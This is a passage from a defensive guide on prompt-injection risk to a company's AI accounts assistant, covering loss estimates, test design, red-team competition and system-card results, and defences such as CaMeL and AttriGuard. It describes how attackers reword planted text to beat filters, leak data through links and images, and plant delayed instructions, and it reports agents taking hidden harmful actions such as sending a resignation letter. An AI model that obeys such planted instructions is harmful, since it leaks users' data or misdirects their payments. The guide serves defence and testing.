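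The other reading is that the threat is still small compared with ordinary intrusion. The yearly breach surveys trace most intrusions to software flaws, stolen logins and deceived employees. Sublime rarely finds the more ambitious injections in email, and only 13 of the 15,387 injections found on the web were designed to extract data. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have little incentive to change their methods while deceiving people works so well.

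Both readings can be correct, because the first is mainly about the trend and the second about the present level. Suppose attacks through AI platforms caused one in 1,000 breaches today, and the number they caused tripled every year while the total number of breaches stayed the same. After three years they would still cause only 2.7% of breaches.

The first reading is based on weaker data. Google measured the increase over only three months, in crude text on public websites, and nobody knows whether targeted emails follow the same trend. The surveys behind the second reading provide better data, but they have no category for such attacks and average over many companies, most of which probably had no AI that could prepare a payment. The second reading therefore describes a typical company today better, but a company that is giving its assistant more authority should plan for the first.

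### An estimate with invented numbers

An owner who has to decide how much to spend on protection needs something more specific than either reading. One way to get it is to multiply four quantities:

expected yearly loss = N × q × s × L,

where N is the number of outside emails the assistant reads in a year, q is the share of them that carry a targeted injection, s is the share of those injections that succeed, and L is the average cost of a success.

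Suppose the assistant reads 200,000 outside emails a year and one in 100,000 carries a targeted injection, which makes two injections a year. If 5% succeed, the company can expect 0.1 successes a year, or one every ten years on average. If each success costs £2 million, the expected loss is £200,000 a year.

All of these inputs are invented, but some evidence supports the success rate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition in which two common strategies, tried about 50,000 and about 103,000 times, each succeeded in 3.4% of attempts. Competitors were trying hard to break the agents, so 3.4% is a better guide to a targeted attack than the 1.6% for crude text from the web.

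The formula only multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. Some inputs could be further off than others. The table changes one input at a time, holding the others fixed.

| Input | First value | Plausible range | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside emails a year | 200,000 | 100,000 to 400,000 | £100,000 to £400,000 |
| Share with a targeted injection | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 | £2,000 to £2 million |
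| Share of injections that succeed | 5% | 0.6% to 70% | £24,000 to £2.8 million |
| Cost of a success | £2 million | £200,000 to £20 million | £20,000 to £2 million |

The range for the success rate runs from the rate Khodayari and colleagues found for commercial models to the rate Ye and colleagues measured for their most effective framings. The other ranges are guesses.

The share of emails with a targeted injection matters most, because it changes the answer by a factor of 1,000 and there is hardly any public data on it. The company can count its emails exactly and test how often injections succeed against its own assistant. It can also limit the loss from a successful one, for example by capping the payments the assistant may prepare, but it cannot control how many attackers write to it.

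The company could try to measure the share of its own mail that contains injections, but this would take a long time. When a check of n emails finds no injections, the upper limit on the true share is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To show that the share is below one in 100,000, the company would have to check 300,000 emails, or 18 months of mail, and find no injections. The result would cover only injections that the check could recognise.

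The estimate also doesn't show how unevenly attacks arrive. Most companies might receive no targeted injections in a year while a few receive dozens, so the average would describe neither group well. A thief who has picked the building company will not stop after one email. If each email has a 5% chance of working and the thief sends 20 with different wording, the chance that at least one works is 64%, assuming the attempts are independent.

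The average cost can be just as misleading. If 99 out of 100 successful attacks cost £100,000 each and the last costs £200 million, the average is about £2.1 million, close to the figure in the example. A company that could easily survive a £100,000 loss could go bankrupt from a £200 million one. For an owner in that position, lowering the worst possible loss is worth more than the resulting fall in the average.

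A year without a successful attack is weak evidence that the company is safe. At an expected rate of 0.1 successful attacks a year, the company has about a 90% chance of having none in a given year and about a 61% chance of having none in five years.

Despite these problems, the formula can help with a decision, because the owner often needs to know only whether an input is above a threshold. Suppose a safeguard costs £50,000 a year and halves the success rate. It pays for itself if the expected loss without it is more than £100,000 a year, which in this example means more than one targeted injection a year. The building company doesn't know whether it receives two a year or ten, but it would buy the safeguard in either case.

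## Testing whether the platform can be turned

The building company can measure one of the figures it guessed in its loss estimate, the share of injections that succeed. To do this, it has to decide beforehand what counts as a success, attack its own assistant as a determined thief would, and count the attempts.

### Setting up the test

A test needs a success condition precise enough that two people reading the same log would agree on whether the attack worked. "The attacker steals confidential data" is too vague for this. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a more precise version. The testers give an AI agent an invented conversation in which a user mentions private information, such as a passport number. The user then asks for a summary of their latest email, which the attacker has written. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the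 private information to the attacker's address, and fails if the agent only summarises the email.

The building company can turn each attacker's goal into an event of this kind. It also needs marker data, harmless invented records that exist nowhere else. If a marker turns up in the wrong place, the company knows where it came from.

| Attacker's goal | Marker | Event that counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
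| Sway a decision | False bank details for an invented supplier | The assistant tells a clerk that the supplier has confirmed them |
| Steal data | An invented employee's salary in the payroll | The salary appears in an acknowledgement, a link or an image address |
| Trigger an action | The number of a test account that the company owns | The assistant puts that number on a payment to someone else |

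The first event shows only that the assistant gave a false answer. To learn whether a clerk would act on it, the company has to include clerks in the test.

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) took two precautions worth copying. They gave their agent a worthless secret and tools that only recorded what it tried to do, so nothing real could leak. They also ran each test twice, once with a clean web page and once with the attacker's text added, and counted the attack as a success only if the agent leaked the secret with the added text but not without it. If the accounts assistant sometimes puts salaries in acknowledgements even without an attack, the company has a serious fault to fix, but it should not blame the planted text.

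The test should cover the whole platform, with its usual filters, permissions, memory and connectors. Rahman and Kim found attacks that worked every time on the model GPT-4o when they reached it through OpenAI's interface for programmers. Attacks of the same kind failed in all 48 valid attempts against the ChatGPT product. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT was using a different model, a filter or stricter standing instructions. They also examined only its replies and did not connect it to any other system. Still, testing only the model would have greatly overestimated how vulnerable ChatGPT was to these attacks. For a company's own platform, testing only the model could easily underestimate the risk, because connectors and broad permissions give an attacker more to exploit.

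An agent's resistance to attack also depends on how it operates. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one attempt had succeeded by the 200th was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

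### What an attack success rate means

An attack success rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts it allows for.

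The 3/n rule that applied to checking the company's email also limits what a perfect score can show. If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the true success rate is probably below about 1%. With 20 attempts, a common number in small studies, it could be as high as 16%. ChatGPT's 48 failures are consistent with a rate of up to 7.4%.

These limits also apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Rahman and Kim first tried ten plainly worded kinds of attack on GPT-4o, 20 times each, and all 200 attempts failed. Statistically, that put the success rate below 1.9%. Other wordings of the same attack then succeeded every time.

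The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which they often are not. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a test by the security company Gray Swan that can be compared with the formula's predictions.

| Attempts | Chance of a success if attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
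| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The gap probably exists because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of working in half of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average is 5%, but after 100 attempts at each scenario the attacker will have succeeded in about half of them, not in the 99% expected if every scenario had a 5% chance. Sending the same text again may also add little, because the model may respond the same way each time.

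The formula can also make an attacker look weaker than they are. It assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed, but a person who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next. The building company should record how many attempts the testers made on each path on its map and how many succeeded, because an average over all the paths could hide one that nearly always works.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

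*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, published in March 2026, gives the results of a public competition run by Gray Swan with the support of AI companies and government institutes. The 464 entrants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios for $40,000 in prizes. Each entrant controlled one item that an agent would read, such as an email, a code file or a web page. They made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded.

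| Model | Developer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.5% |

These are the highest and lowest rates and three in between. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against one as against the other.

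Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but entrants found at least one successful attack on it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. They succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For an owner who wants to know whether a patient attacker would get through, these counts are more useful than the success rate per attempt.

The rates also depend on a strict definition of success. In most scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and then give the user a final answer that did not reveal it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the remaining conditions in about half of those. The 16% figure is the relevant one for actions that nobody checks. For example, if the accounts assistant emails salary data to a thief at night, telling a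 clerk the next morning does not undo the leak.

Entrants in the competition could see the agent's conversation with the user and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real outsider seldom would, and these advantages pushed the attack success rates up. But entrants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and the rates count the rest as failures, which pushed them down. Someone who tried out many rough drafts would have lowered a model's rate without showing that the model was any safer.

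The organisers later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A company that wants a demanding test should therefore use attacks that have succeeded against the strongest models. The organisers have published their test environment but not most of the attacks, and offer to run the full set on request.

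### Testers who adapt to the defences

The quickest way to test an assistant is to run a list of known attacks against it. This will expose gross faults, but a good result is only weak evidence that the assistant would withstand new attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing against fixed lists or weak automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

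In each round of the automated attacks, a program proposed some texts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the best ones to produce the next batch. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

Two of the defences tried to keep the model on the user's task. One marked which text the model should trust, and the other repeated the user's request after the untrusted material. The ready-made attacks in a standard benchmark had success rates as low as 1%, but the adaptive search had a success rate above 95% against both defences. Human competitors found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

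Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and some of their methods needed access to a model's internal workings. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, rather than how much effort it would take. A thief who is after one payment might give up much sooner. A company can still learn from their approach by telling its testers which safeguards it uses, letting them see how the assistant responds and giving them time to revise their attacks.

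The result also depends on how good the testers are. OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find attacks, on its own copy of the Gray Swan competition's scenarios. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. A company that had hired only the human testers would have thought the same model far safer than it was.

### How much rewording can change

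Attackers can also adapt their attacks by hand, as Rahman and Kim did in August 2026. They gave an agent a worthless secret and a rule that it could send the secret to only one trusted site. The agent then read a web page written by the attacker and chose one action. After plainly worded attacks failed on GPT-4o, they kept the same goal but made the leak look like a routine technical part of the task. Across eight versions, including a plain one for comparison, the attack succeeded 40% of the time, and two versions worked every time.

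They then rewrote one of those two in five ways. Some versions never worked and others always did, and the average success rate was 52%. That average understates the danger, because an attacker who sent three emails, each using a different version, would have about a 96% chance that at least one worked.

The figure of 96% comes from five versions of one successful text. When the researchers reworded the other attack that had worked every time, the average success rate was only 14%. Thirteen attacks that they wrote from scratch failed in all 130 attempts. The hard part seems to be finding a text that works at all. Once an attacker has found or bought one, variations take little effort to produce.

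Five of the six models in the study were much more vulnerable to the reworded attacks than to the plain ones. All six are old or small, so the percentages may not hold for current models. Testers can still copy the method easily. When an attack on the accounts assistant fails, they should rewrite it several times and try each version more than once before they mark that path as resistant.

### What AI companies report about their own models

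In September 2026, Anthropic published test results for Claude Fable 5.1 in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The test used a fixed set of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan had selected from its competitions because they worked on many models. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15 attempts.

Anthropic also reported on an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models. In the same scenarios, 9.26% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and it succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40. Anthropic's products add probes that look for injected instructions before the model acts on them. With these switched on, the success rate fell to 2.05%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success fell to 18.

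OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for the previous model, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

Google's description of its testing method gives no success rates, but Anthropic recently reported that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. This was the lowest rate in the test for any model not made by Anthropic, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

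| Model | Published by | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Gray Swan's fixed attacks | 1.0% with 15 attempts |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Trained attacker, coding only | 9.26% per attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI's own automated attacks | 0.21% per attempt |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Anthropic | Gray Swan's fixed attacks | 9.2% with 15 attempts |

The figures in the last column do not establish that GPT-6 Astra is the safest of the three models, although its result looks best. OpenAI tested it against automated attacks from GPT-Red, and had used the same approach to train it to resist. Its resistance to these attacks is a real achievement, but may not carry over to a different attacker. The two figures for Fable 5.1 show how much results can depend on the attacker. In coding scenarios, the fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time even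 with 15 attempts, while the trained attacker succeeded in 9.26% of single attempts.

The choice of test can change which model looks more secure. An attacker with 15 of the fixed attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% of the time against Claude Opus 5. The trained attacker did better against Fable 5.1, succeeding in 9.26% of attempts, compared with 2.68% against Opus 5 in the same reasoning mode.

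The figures for Claude and Gemini come from the same set of attacks, which makes them easier to compare, but the test conditions differed. Anthropic's models ran without their special protection against injection, while the other companies' public services may have included such protection. In 23% of runs, a safety filter also diverted requests meant for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This made little difference, since attacks succeeded at similarly low rates on both models.

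Anthropic also left out models that entrants had attacked in the competitions. Many of the attacks were tailored to those models, so they would have looked worse than models the entrants had never seen. The choice is reasonable, but it means a model's score depends partly on whether it was attacked in the competitions.

All these figures date quickly. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) was already reviewing the system card for Fable 5.1's successor in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The figures also don't measure a particular company's chance of a breach, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* pointed out about OpenAI's earlier results. The building company can use them to choose which models to try, but it still has to test the one it picks with its own mailbox, permissions and connectors.

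### Good scores for bad reasons

An agent can pass an injection test because it never reads the planted text. For example, an accounts assistant that never opened its mailbox would pass every test of injection by email. This problem can be less obvious in real tests. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) planted text in the result of one of an agent's first five tool calls, with 20 trials for each position. GPT-4o-mini followed the text in 60% of trials when it was in the first result, 20% when it was in the second and none when it was in the fourth or fifth.

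The model usually finished the task before reaching text planted in later results, so its lower rate of obedience there does not show that it became more careful as it worked. When the text was in the second result, the model read it in only seven of the 20 trials and obeyed it in four of those seven. None of the tasks needed more than three tools, so the model was unlikely to read text in the fourth or fifth result. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the planted text. Rashidi attributes this partly to real resistance and partly to the model's reluctance to use its tools.

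The building company's testers should separate failed attacks in which the assistant read the text but did not follow it from those in which it never read the text. An assistant that missed the text in one test might read it when a clerk asks a slightly different question.

They should also give the assistant ordinary work under the same settings and measure how much it completes. A filter that held back every email containing a request would stop many injections, but it would also stop most invoices, since an invoice asks for money. If the assistant resisted every attack but processed only half of the genuine invoices, the company would lose much of what it wanted the assistant for. Someone would probably loosen the filter within a week, and the test result would no longer apply.

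Tests can also miss weaknesses when the people who design a safeguard choose the attacks that test it. Rahman and Kim showed this with their own filter, which they wrote to catch the secret as it left, even if the agent had disguised it. The filter stopped every disguise they had planned for. They then tried three that they had not written it to recognise, and one of these got past the filter every time they used it. The building company could avoid this by having someone other than the assistant's administrator write some of the attacks and keep them secret until the safeguards are finished.

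### Testing again after a change

Changing the model can make an assistant much easier or much harder to attack. When the competition's organisers reran their successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The building company should repeat its test whenever it or a supplier changes the model, or when someone adds a connector or widens a permission. It should also ask suppliers whether they ever divert requests to another model, as Anthropic does, because the assistant may then be using one the company has not considered.

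Attacks that worked before are a good place to start because they show whether a fix still holds. They become less useful as suppliers train models to resist them. OpenAI, for example, has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models nearly always passed. Testers therefore need to add new attacks each time they test.

Small changes in the score may be due to chance. Rahman and Kim ran the same set of attacks on GPT-4o twice with identical settings, and 51 of 160 attempts succeeded in one run and 64 in the other. If the company had installed a new filter between two such runs, it might have wrongly concluded that the filter made the assistant less safe. Repeating the attacks several times with both the old and new settings would show how much the score varies by chance.

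The automated part of a test can be cheap enough to run after every change. Rashidi's 460 trials took about 25 minutes and cost less than $0.36 in model fees. Skilled testers who adapt their attacks cost far more, so the company might bring them in once a year and before it gives the assistant a new power, such as releasing payments without a manager.

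## Limiting, detecting and containing an attack

However well the building company tests its accounts assistant, some attack will probably still work, so its controls need to limit the damage as well as make attacks less likely to succeed. The owner should start with controls that work whatever the model does. For example, if the assistant can't open the payroll, it can't leak a salary, however an attacker words the request. A filter for planted instructions should come last because it has to recognise each new wording.

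### Removing a source, a data store or an action

The easiest control is to remove data the assistant doesn't need. The payroll is in the finance folder only because someone once saved it there. Moving it might take an afternoon, and hidden text in a supplier's PDF could then no longer make the assistant leak salaries. The assistant also doesn't need to read the comment box in the supplier form when it prepares payments. If the accounting system stops passing on the comments, a thief can't use them to redirect a payment, but a clerk will have to read them instead.

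Removing other access would limit the assistant's work more. If it stopped reading the invoice mailbox, strangers could not write to it at all, but reading invoices is most of its job. Removing some access also does nothing to protect the access the assistant keeps.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider simplifying or dropping repetitive tasks instead of automating them. Preparing payments is not low-risk, so a company that followed this advice would not give the job to an agent. Many companies will do it anyway, because automating sensitive tasks often saves the most money. They can still follow the agencies' advice to introduce an agent in stages. The building company could let the assistant sort invoices for a few months before it prepares any payments.

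### Least privilege for each user and task

The assistant's remaining access should cover only the current user and task. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends credentials that expire when a job is complete and a new permission check for each request. A system that checks only when the agent starts may keep relying on an approval that no longer applies. Agents should also be unable to change their own permissions.

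For the accounts assistant, this means giving the night account access only to new invoices instead of the whole finance folder. When a clerk asks about one supplier during the day, the system could issue a token that opens that supplier's record for ten minutes. A request for every supplier's bank details could require a second login check, which would hinder a thief who has only the clerk's password.

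NIST, the US standards institute, wrote in August 2026 that companies can already issue tightly limited tokens, including ones that only a named service will accept. The harder problem is that many companies still grant access through broad roles such as "finance staff". Moving to a newer login system does not fix this, because someone still has to decide what each role needs.

Agents make that decision harder. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, and how to judge an answer that combines several sources. For example, a clerk might be allowed to see each invoice for a building project but not the profit margin the assistant could work out from them.

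David C recommends a principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a stranger's email, the accounts assistant could then do only what the company would let a stranger do, such as add an invoice to a queue. This would stop most planted instructions from doing serious harm. Applied strictly, it would also stop the assistant from reading an invoice and then preparing the payment, so the company would have to split the work between two agents.

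Least privilege does not prevent misuse of access that the task needs. For example, an assistant that must enter account numbers on payments can still enter the wrong one.

### Closing exit channels

To prevent data theft, the company can restrict how information leaves. It could stop the assistant's answers from loading images and show web addresses as plain text. It could also let the assistant contact only those outside addresses on a short approved list. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends such a list where possible, with all permitted traffic passing through a monitored gateway.

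The acknowledgements need more thought because the company wants to send them. It could use a fixed message containing only the date and the invoice number, and send it to the address in the supplier's record instead of to whoever wrote in. Ordinary software should fill in the invoice number or check it against the invoice, because otherwise an attacker could get the model to put a salary there.

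These restrictions make the assistant less convenient, because staff can't click on its links and suppliers get stiff replies. The restrictions can also fail when an approved site passes data on, as in EchoLeak, or when its domain registration expires, as in ForcedLeak. They don't prevent a false answer or a misdirected payment, because neither requires data to leave the company.

### Separating reading from acting

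The company can also separate the part of the system that reads strangers' text from the part with powerful tools. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests different roles for agents that read and agents that act, with strict controls on what passes between them.

At the building company, a reading agent without tools could open each invoice and fill in a form with the supplier, invoice number, amount and due date. Ordinary software would check that the supplier exists and that the amount is a number. A second agent would prepare the payment from the form without seeing the invoice. Hidden text in the invoice might still make the first agent enter a wrong amount, but an instruction to open other files could not reach the second agent. This protection would disappear if someone added a "notes" field to the form, because that field could carry such an instruction.

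### CaMeL

CaMeL is a more general version of this separation. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and the university ETH Zurich, published it in 2025. It works in five steps:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and a list of tools, but no emails, files or records. It writes a short program for the whole task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
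3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, such as the due date on an invoice, a second model reads the text and returns the fact in a fixed format. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. A value worked out from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before a tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules. If the call would break a rule, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

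Suppose a clerk asks for all payments due this month. The planning model writes a program that lists the unpaid invoices, takes each supplier's account number from the bank details field and prepares the payments. The thief's comment in the supplier form cannot add a step, because the planning model finished the program before the system opened any records. An invoice might still trick the second model into returning the thief's account number. A rule that account numbers must come from the bank details field would then block the payment.

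CaMeL works poorly on tasks where the next step depends on what the text says. If the clerk asks the assistant to deal with whatever suppliers have written today, the planning model can't determine which steps to write. The company also has to write the rules and keep them correct. The rules would not help if the bank details field already contained the thief's number.

The separation can also fail between tasks. Brodt and colleagues describe a way round designs that plan first and act later. Planted text makes the component that reads it pass on a conditional instruction, such as one to act when the user next says thanks. If the system carries that instruction into the next conversation, the planner may follow it. The calendar attack on the flat in Tel Aviv used the same kind of delay.

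### AttriGuard

In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to keep more of the agent's flexibility. Their method lets an agent read untrusted text and decide what to do next, but before each tool call runs, it checks whether the agent would still make the call if that text were less commanding.

AttriGuard first has a model rewrite the untrusted text. The model turns computer-style structures into plain sentences and changes "you should send the report" into a statement that the text says the report should be sent. A stricter setting also weakens the reasons the text gives. AttriGuard then gives the agent the same request and history of actions, but with the rewritten text, and checks which tool calls it proposes. If the agent no longer proposes the tool it originally called, AttriGuard blocks the original call. If the agent proposes the same tool with different details, another model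 judges whether the original call still fits the user's request.

Suppose an invoice contains a hidden order to email the payroll to an outside address. If the order were rewritten as a mere report, the agent would probably have no reason to open the payroll, so AttriGuard would block the call.

He and colleagues compared their method with CaMeL and other defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. The table gives results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. PromptArmor, which uses a model to remove planted instructions from text, and MELON are both detectors. The fixed attacks were of four standard kinds. In the adaptive test, an automated attacker with information about the defence had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases.

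| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Cases the adaptive attacker broke | Tasks completed without an attack | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | Not tested | 57.6% | 11 seconds |
| CaMeL | 0% | Not tested | 38.0% | 165 seconds |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 67.4% | 32 seconds |
| PromptArmor | 0.5% | 29.5% | 54.4% | 21 seconds |
| MELON | 0.3% | 82.0% | 54.4% | 17 seconds |

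In this test, the agent secured with CaMeL completed about a third fewer tasks than the undefended agent and took 14 times as long. With AttriGuard, the agent completed more tasks than the undefended agent on Gemini but slightly fewer on Meta's Llama 3.3, so AttriGuard probably does not improve task completion in general.

These figures come from AttriGuard's own designers, who used models that are now old. A stronger planning model might write better programs for CaMeL. The adaptive result is also uncertain, because the attacker succeeded in four of only 61 cases, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 16%. AttriGuard used its stricter setting in that test but not in the others.

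The AttriGuard paper does not claim that its defence is provably secure, because the agent still reads the attacker's text while it plans. The paper also does not cover attacks that only change what the agent writes, or cases where the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says.

AttriGuard could also miss a plain falsehood. It weakens commands but tries to preserve facts, so a false statement that the cement supplier has changed banks might survive the rewriting. The agent could then propose the same wrong payment both times. CaMeL's rule about the source of an account number would better protect the building company, whose monthly payments are predictable enough to plan in advance.

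### Human approval

People can catch mistakes that no rule covers, but only if they check carefully. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse. It says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an attacker could trick the agent into treating a payment as routine and making it without approval.

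People who have to approve actions all day soon do it out of habit, which may be why so few testers in Anthropic's study refused a dangerous command. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*, a commentary on NIST's August post, calls a system that asks about every tool call a "pop-up farm" and advises keeping approval for rare steps with serious consequences.

Suppose the building company makes 300 payments a month and four of them go to an account it has never paid before. If the manager has to approve all 300, the four will look like the rest. The company could instead automatically release payments to known accounts, up to a limit, and have the manager examine the four to the new account. The approval screen should take its information directly from the accounting system, not from the assistant's summary, and show the old and new account numbers side by side.

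To confirm a change to a supplier's account details, someone should also phone the supplier on a number the company already had. This is the only control so far that stops a clerk from updating the record because of a forged email. The call takes a few minutes per change, and it works only if staff make it even when a supplier is demanding urgent payment.

The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that people also approve those with high stakes. Agent approval costs less than a manager's time, but the agents may share a weakness. For example, if they all run on the same model and read the same invoice, one piece of text could fool them all.

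### Filters and model training

Filters and training come last because they work only some of the time, and the owner can't tell in advance when they will fail. They are still worth having, because a filter that stops nine in ten attacks leaves fewer for the other controls to handle and may give an early warning. Training may also help against false answers, which permissions and exit controls do not affect.

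A good result against known attacks can mislead here too, since MELON stopped almost every fixed attack but failed in most adaptive cases. Some filters also block a lot of legitimate work. With PIGuard, the Gemini agent completed 34.8% of its tasks, compared with 57.6% without a defence.

David C notes that marking outside text as data can make attacks harder, and cites research by Microsoft. He and colleagues found that a method of this kind made little difference in their tests. On Gemini, attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with it and 16.9% without it. On Llama, they succeeded 14.1% of the time with it and 15.5% without it. The method takes little effort to add, but the company shouldn't rely on it. David C also warns buyers about any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

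Training can work better. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injection, reduced the success rate of one fixed attack from 22.1% to 0.8%. It also completed more tasks, mainly because it made fewer formatting errors when calling tools. The adaptive attacker still succeeded against it in 24.6% of cases.

### Which control closes which path

The building company can now return to the six paths on its map.

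| Where the path starts | Control that closes or narrows it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A forged email about new bank details | A phone call to the supplier before anyone changes the record | A clerk skips the call |
| A comment in the supplier form | Taking account numbers only from the bank details field | Someone has already changed that field |
| Hidden text in a supplier's PDF | Removing the night account's access to the payroll, and fixed acknowledgements | The assistant misreads the invoice itself |
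| A clerk's stolen password | A second login check for large requests | The thief looks up a few suppliers at a time |
| An altered connector | Approving each update, and letting the connector contact only the accounting system | A harmful change gets through the review |
| The contractor's editing rights | Ending them with the contract, and requiring a second person to approve changes | An attacker controls both people's accounts |

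Filters and model training are not in the middle column. They could reduce the number of successful attacks on the first three paths, but would not close any of them. On the last three paths, the attacker doesn't need to fool the model.

### The dispute over a cure

Few people who work on prompt injection expect a complete cure soon. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares it to online scams and says it is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". David C reached a similar conclusion two weeks earlier. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also writes that it is not a problem to solve and move on from. They disagree more about where to focus their efforts.

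OpenAI emphasises making models steadily harder to fool. It trained a model to attack the agent in Atlas, its web browser. This model tests draft attacks in a simulator, where it sees how the agent reasons and acts in response. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find attacks before criminals do. In one test, the attacking model planted an email that told the agent to resign on the user's behalf. When the user later asked for an out-of-office message, the agent sent a resignation letter to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent to resist the attacks it finds.

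This approach protects general-purpose agents whose tasks nobody can plan in advance, and customers benefit without redesigning anything. It has also produced large gains, such as the fall in successful injections that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. If models keep improving at that rate, ordinary criminals might find other crimes more profitable.

But even at that model's low failure rate of 0.21% per attempt, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Pant and colleagues' theorem also rules out a guarantee for models of the usual kind.

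David C would put more effort into ordinary software that limits what the system can do even when an attacker has fooled the model. For example, a rule about where account numbers may come from works as well on an attacker's 1,000th attempt as on the first. Many companies and researchers want this kind of protection. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists a layer of fixed rules among the most common requests in responses to a NIST consultation.

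One argument against relying on design is that strict rules make agents less useful, as CaMeL's results suggest. Another is that someone has to foresee what the rules should forbid. The rules also mostly govern actions, so an assistant that can't make a forbidden payment may still mislead a clerk into thinking a supplier has changed banks.

The disagreement arises partly because people are considering different products. A browser agent must handle almost any website and request, which makes fixed rules hard to write. The accounts assistant does the same few jobs every month, and one successful attack could cost millions. Its owner should rely mainly on the system's design and treat a more robust model as extra protection. For an assistant that summarises public web pages and has no access to private data, a robust model may be enough.

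The two approaches also work together. OpenAI uses safeguards outside the model and advises users to keep agents logged out of sites they don't need, to check confirmation requests and to give narrow instructions. Google combines model training with fixed rules on web addresses, user confirmation and which tools an agent may use in sequence. Gavish explains that Google can change those rules faster than retrain a model, so it changes them first when responding to a new attack.

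### What to log

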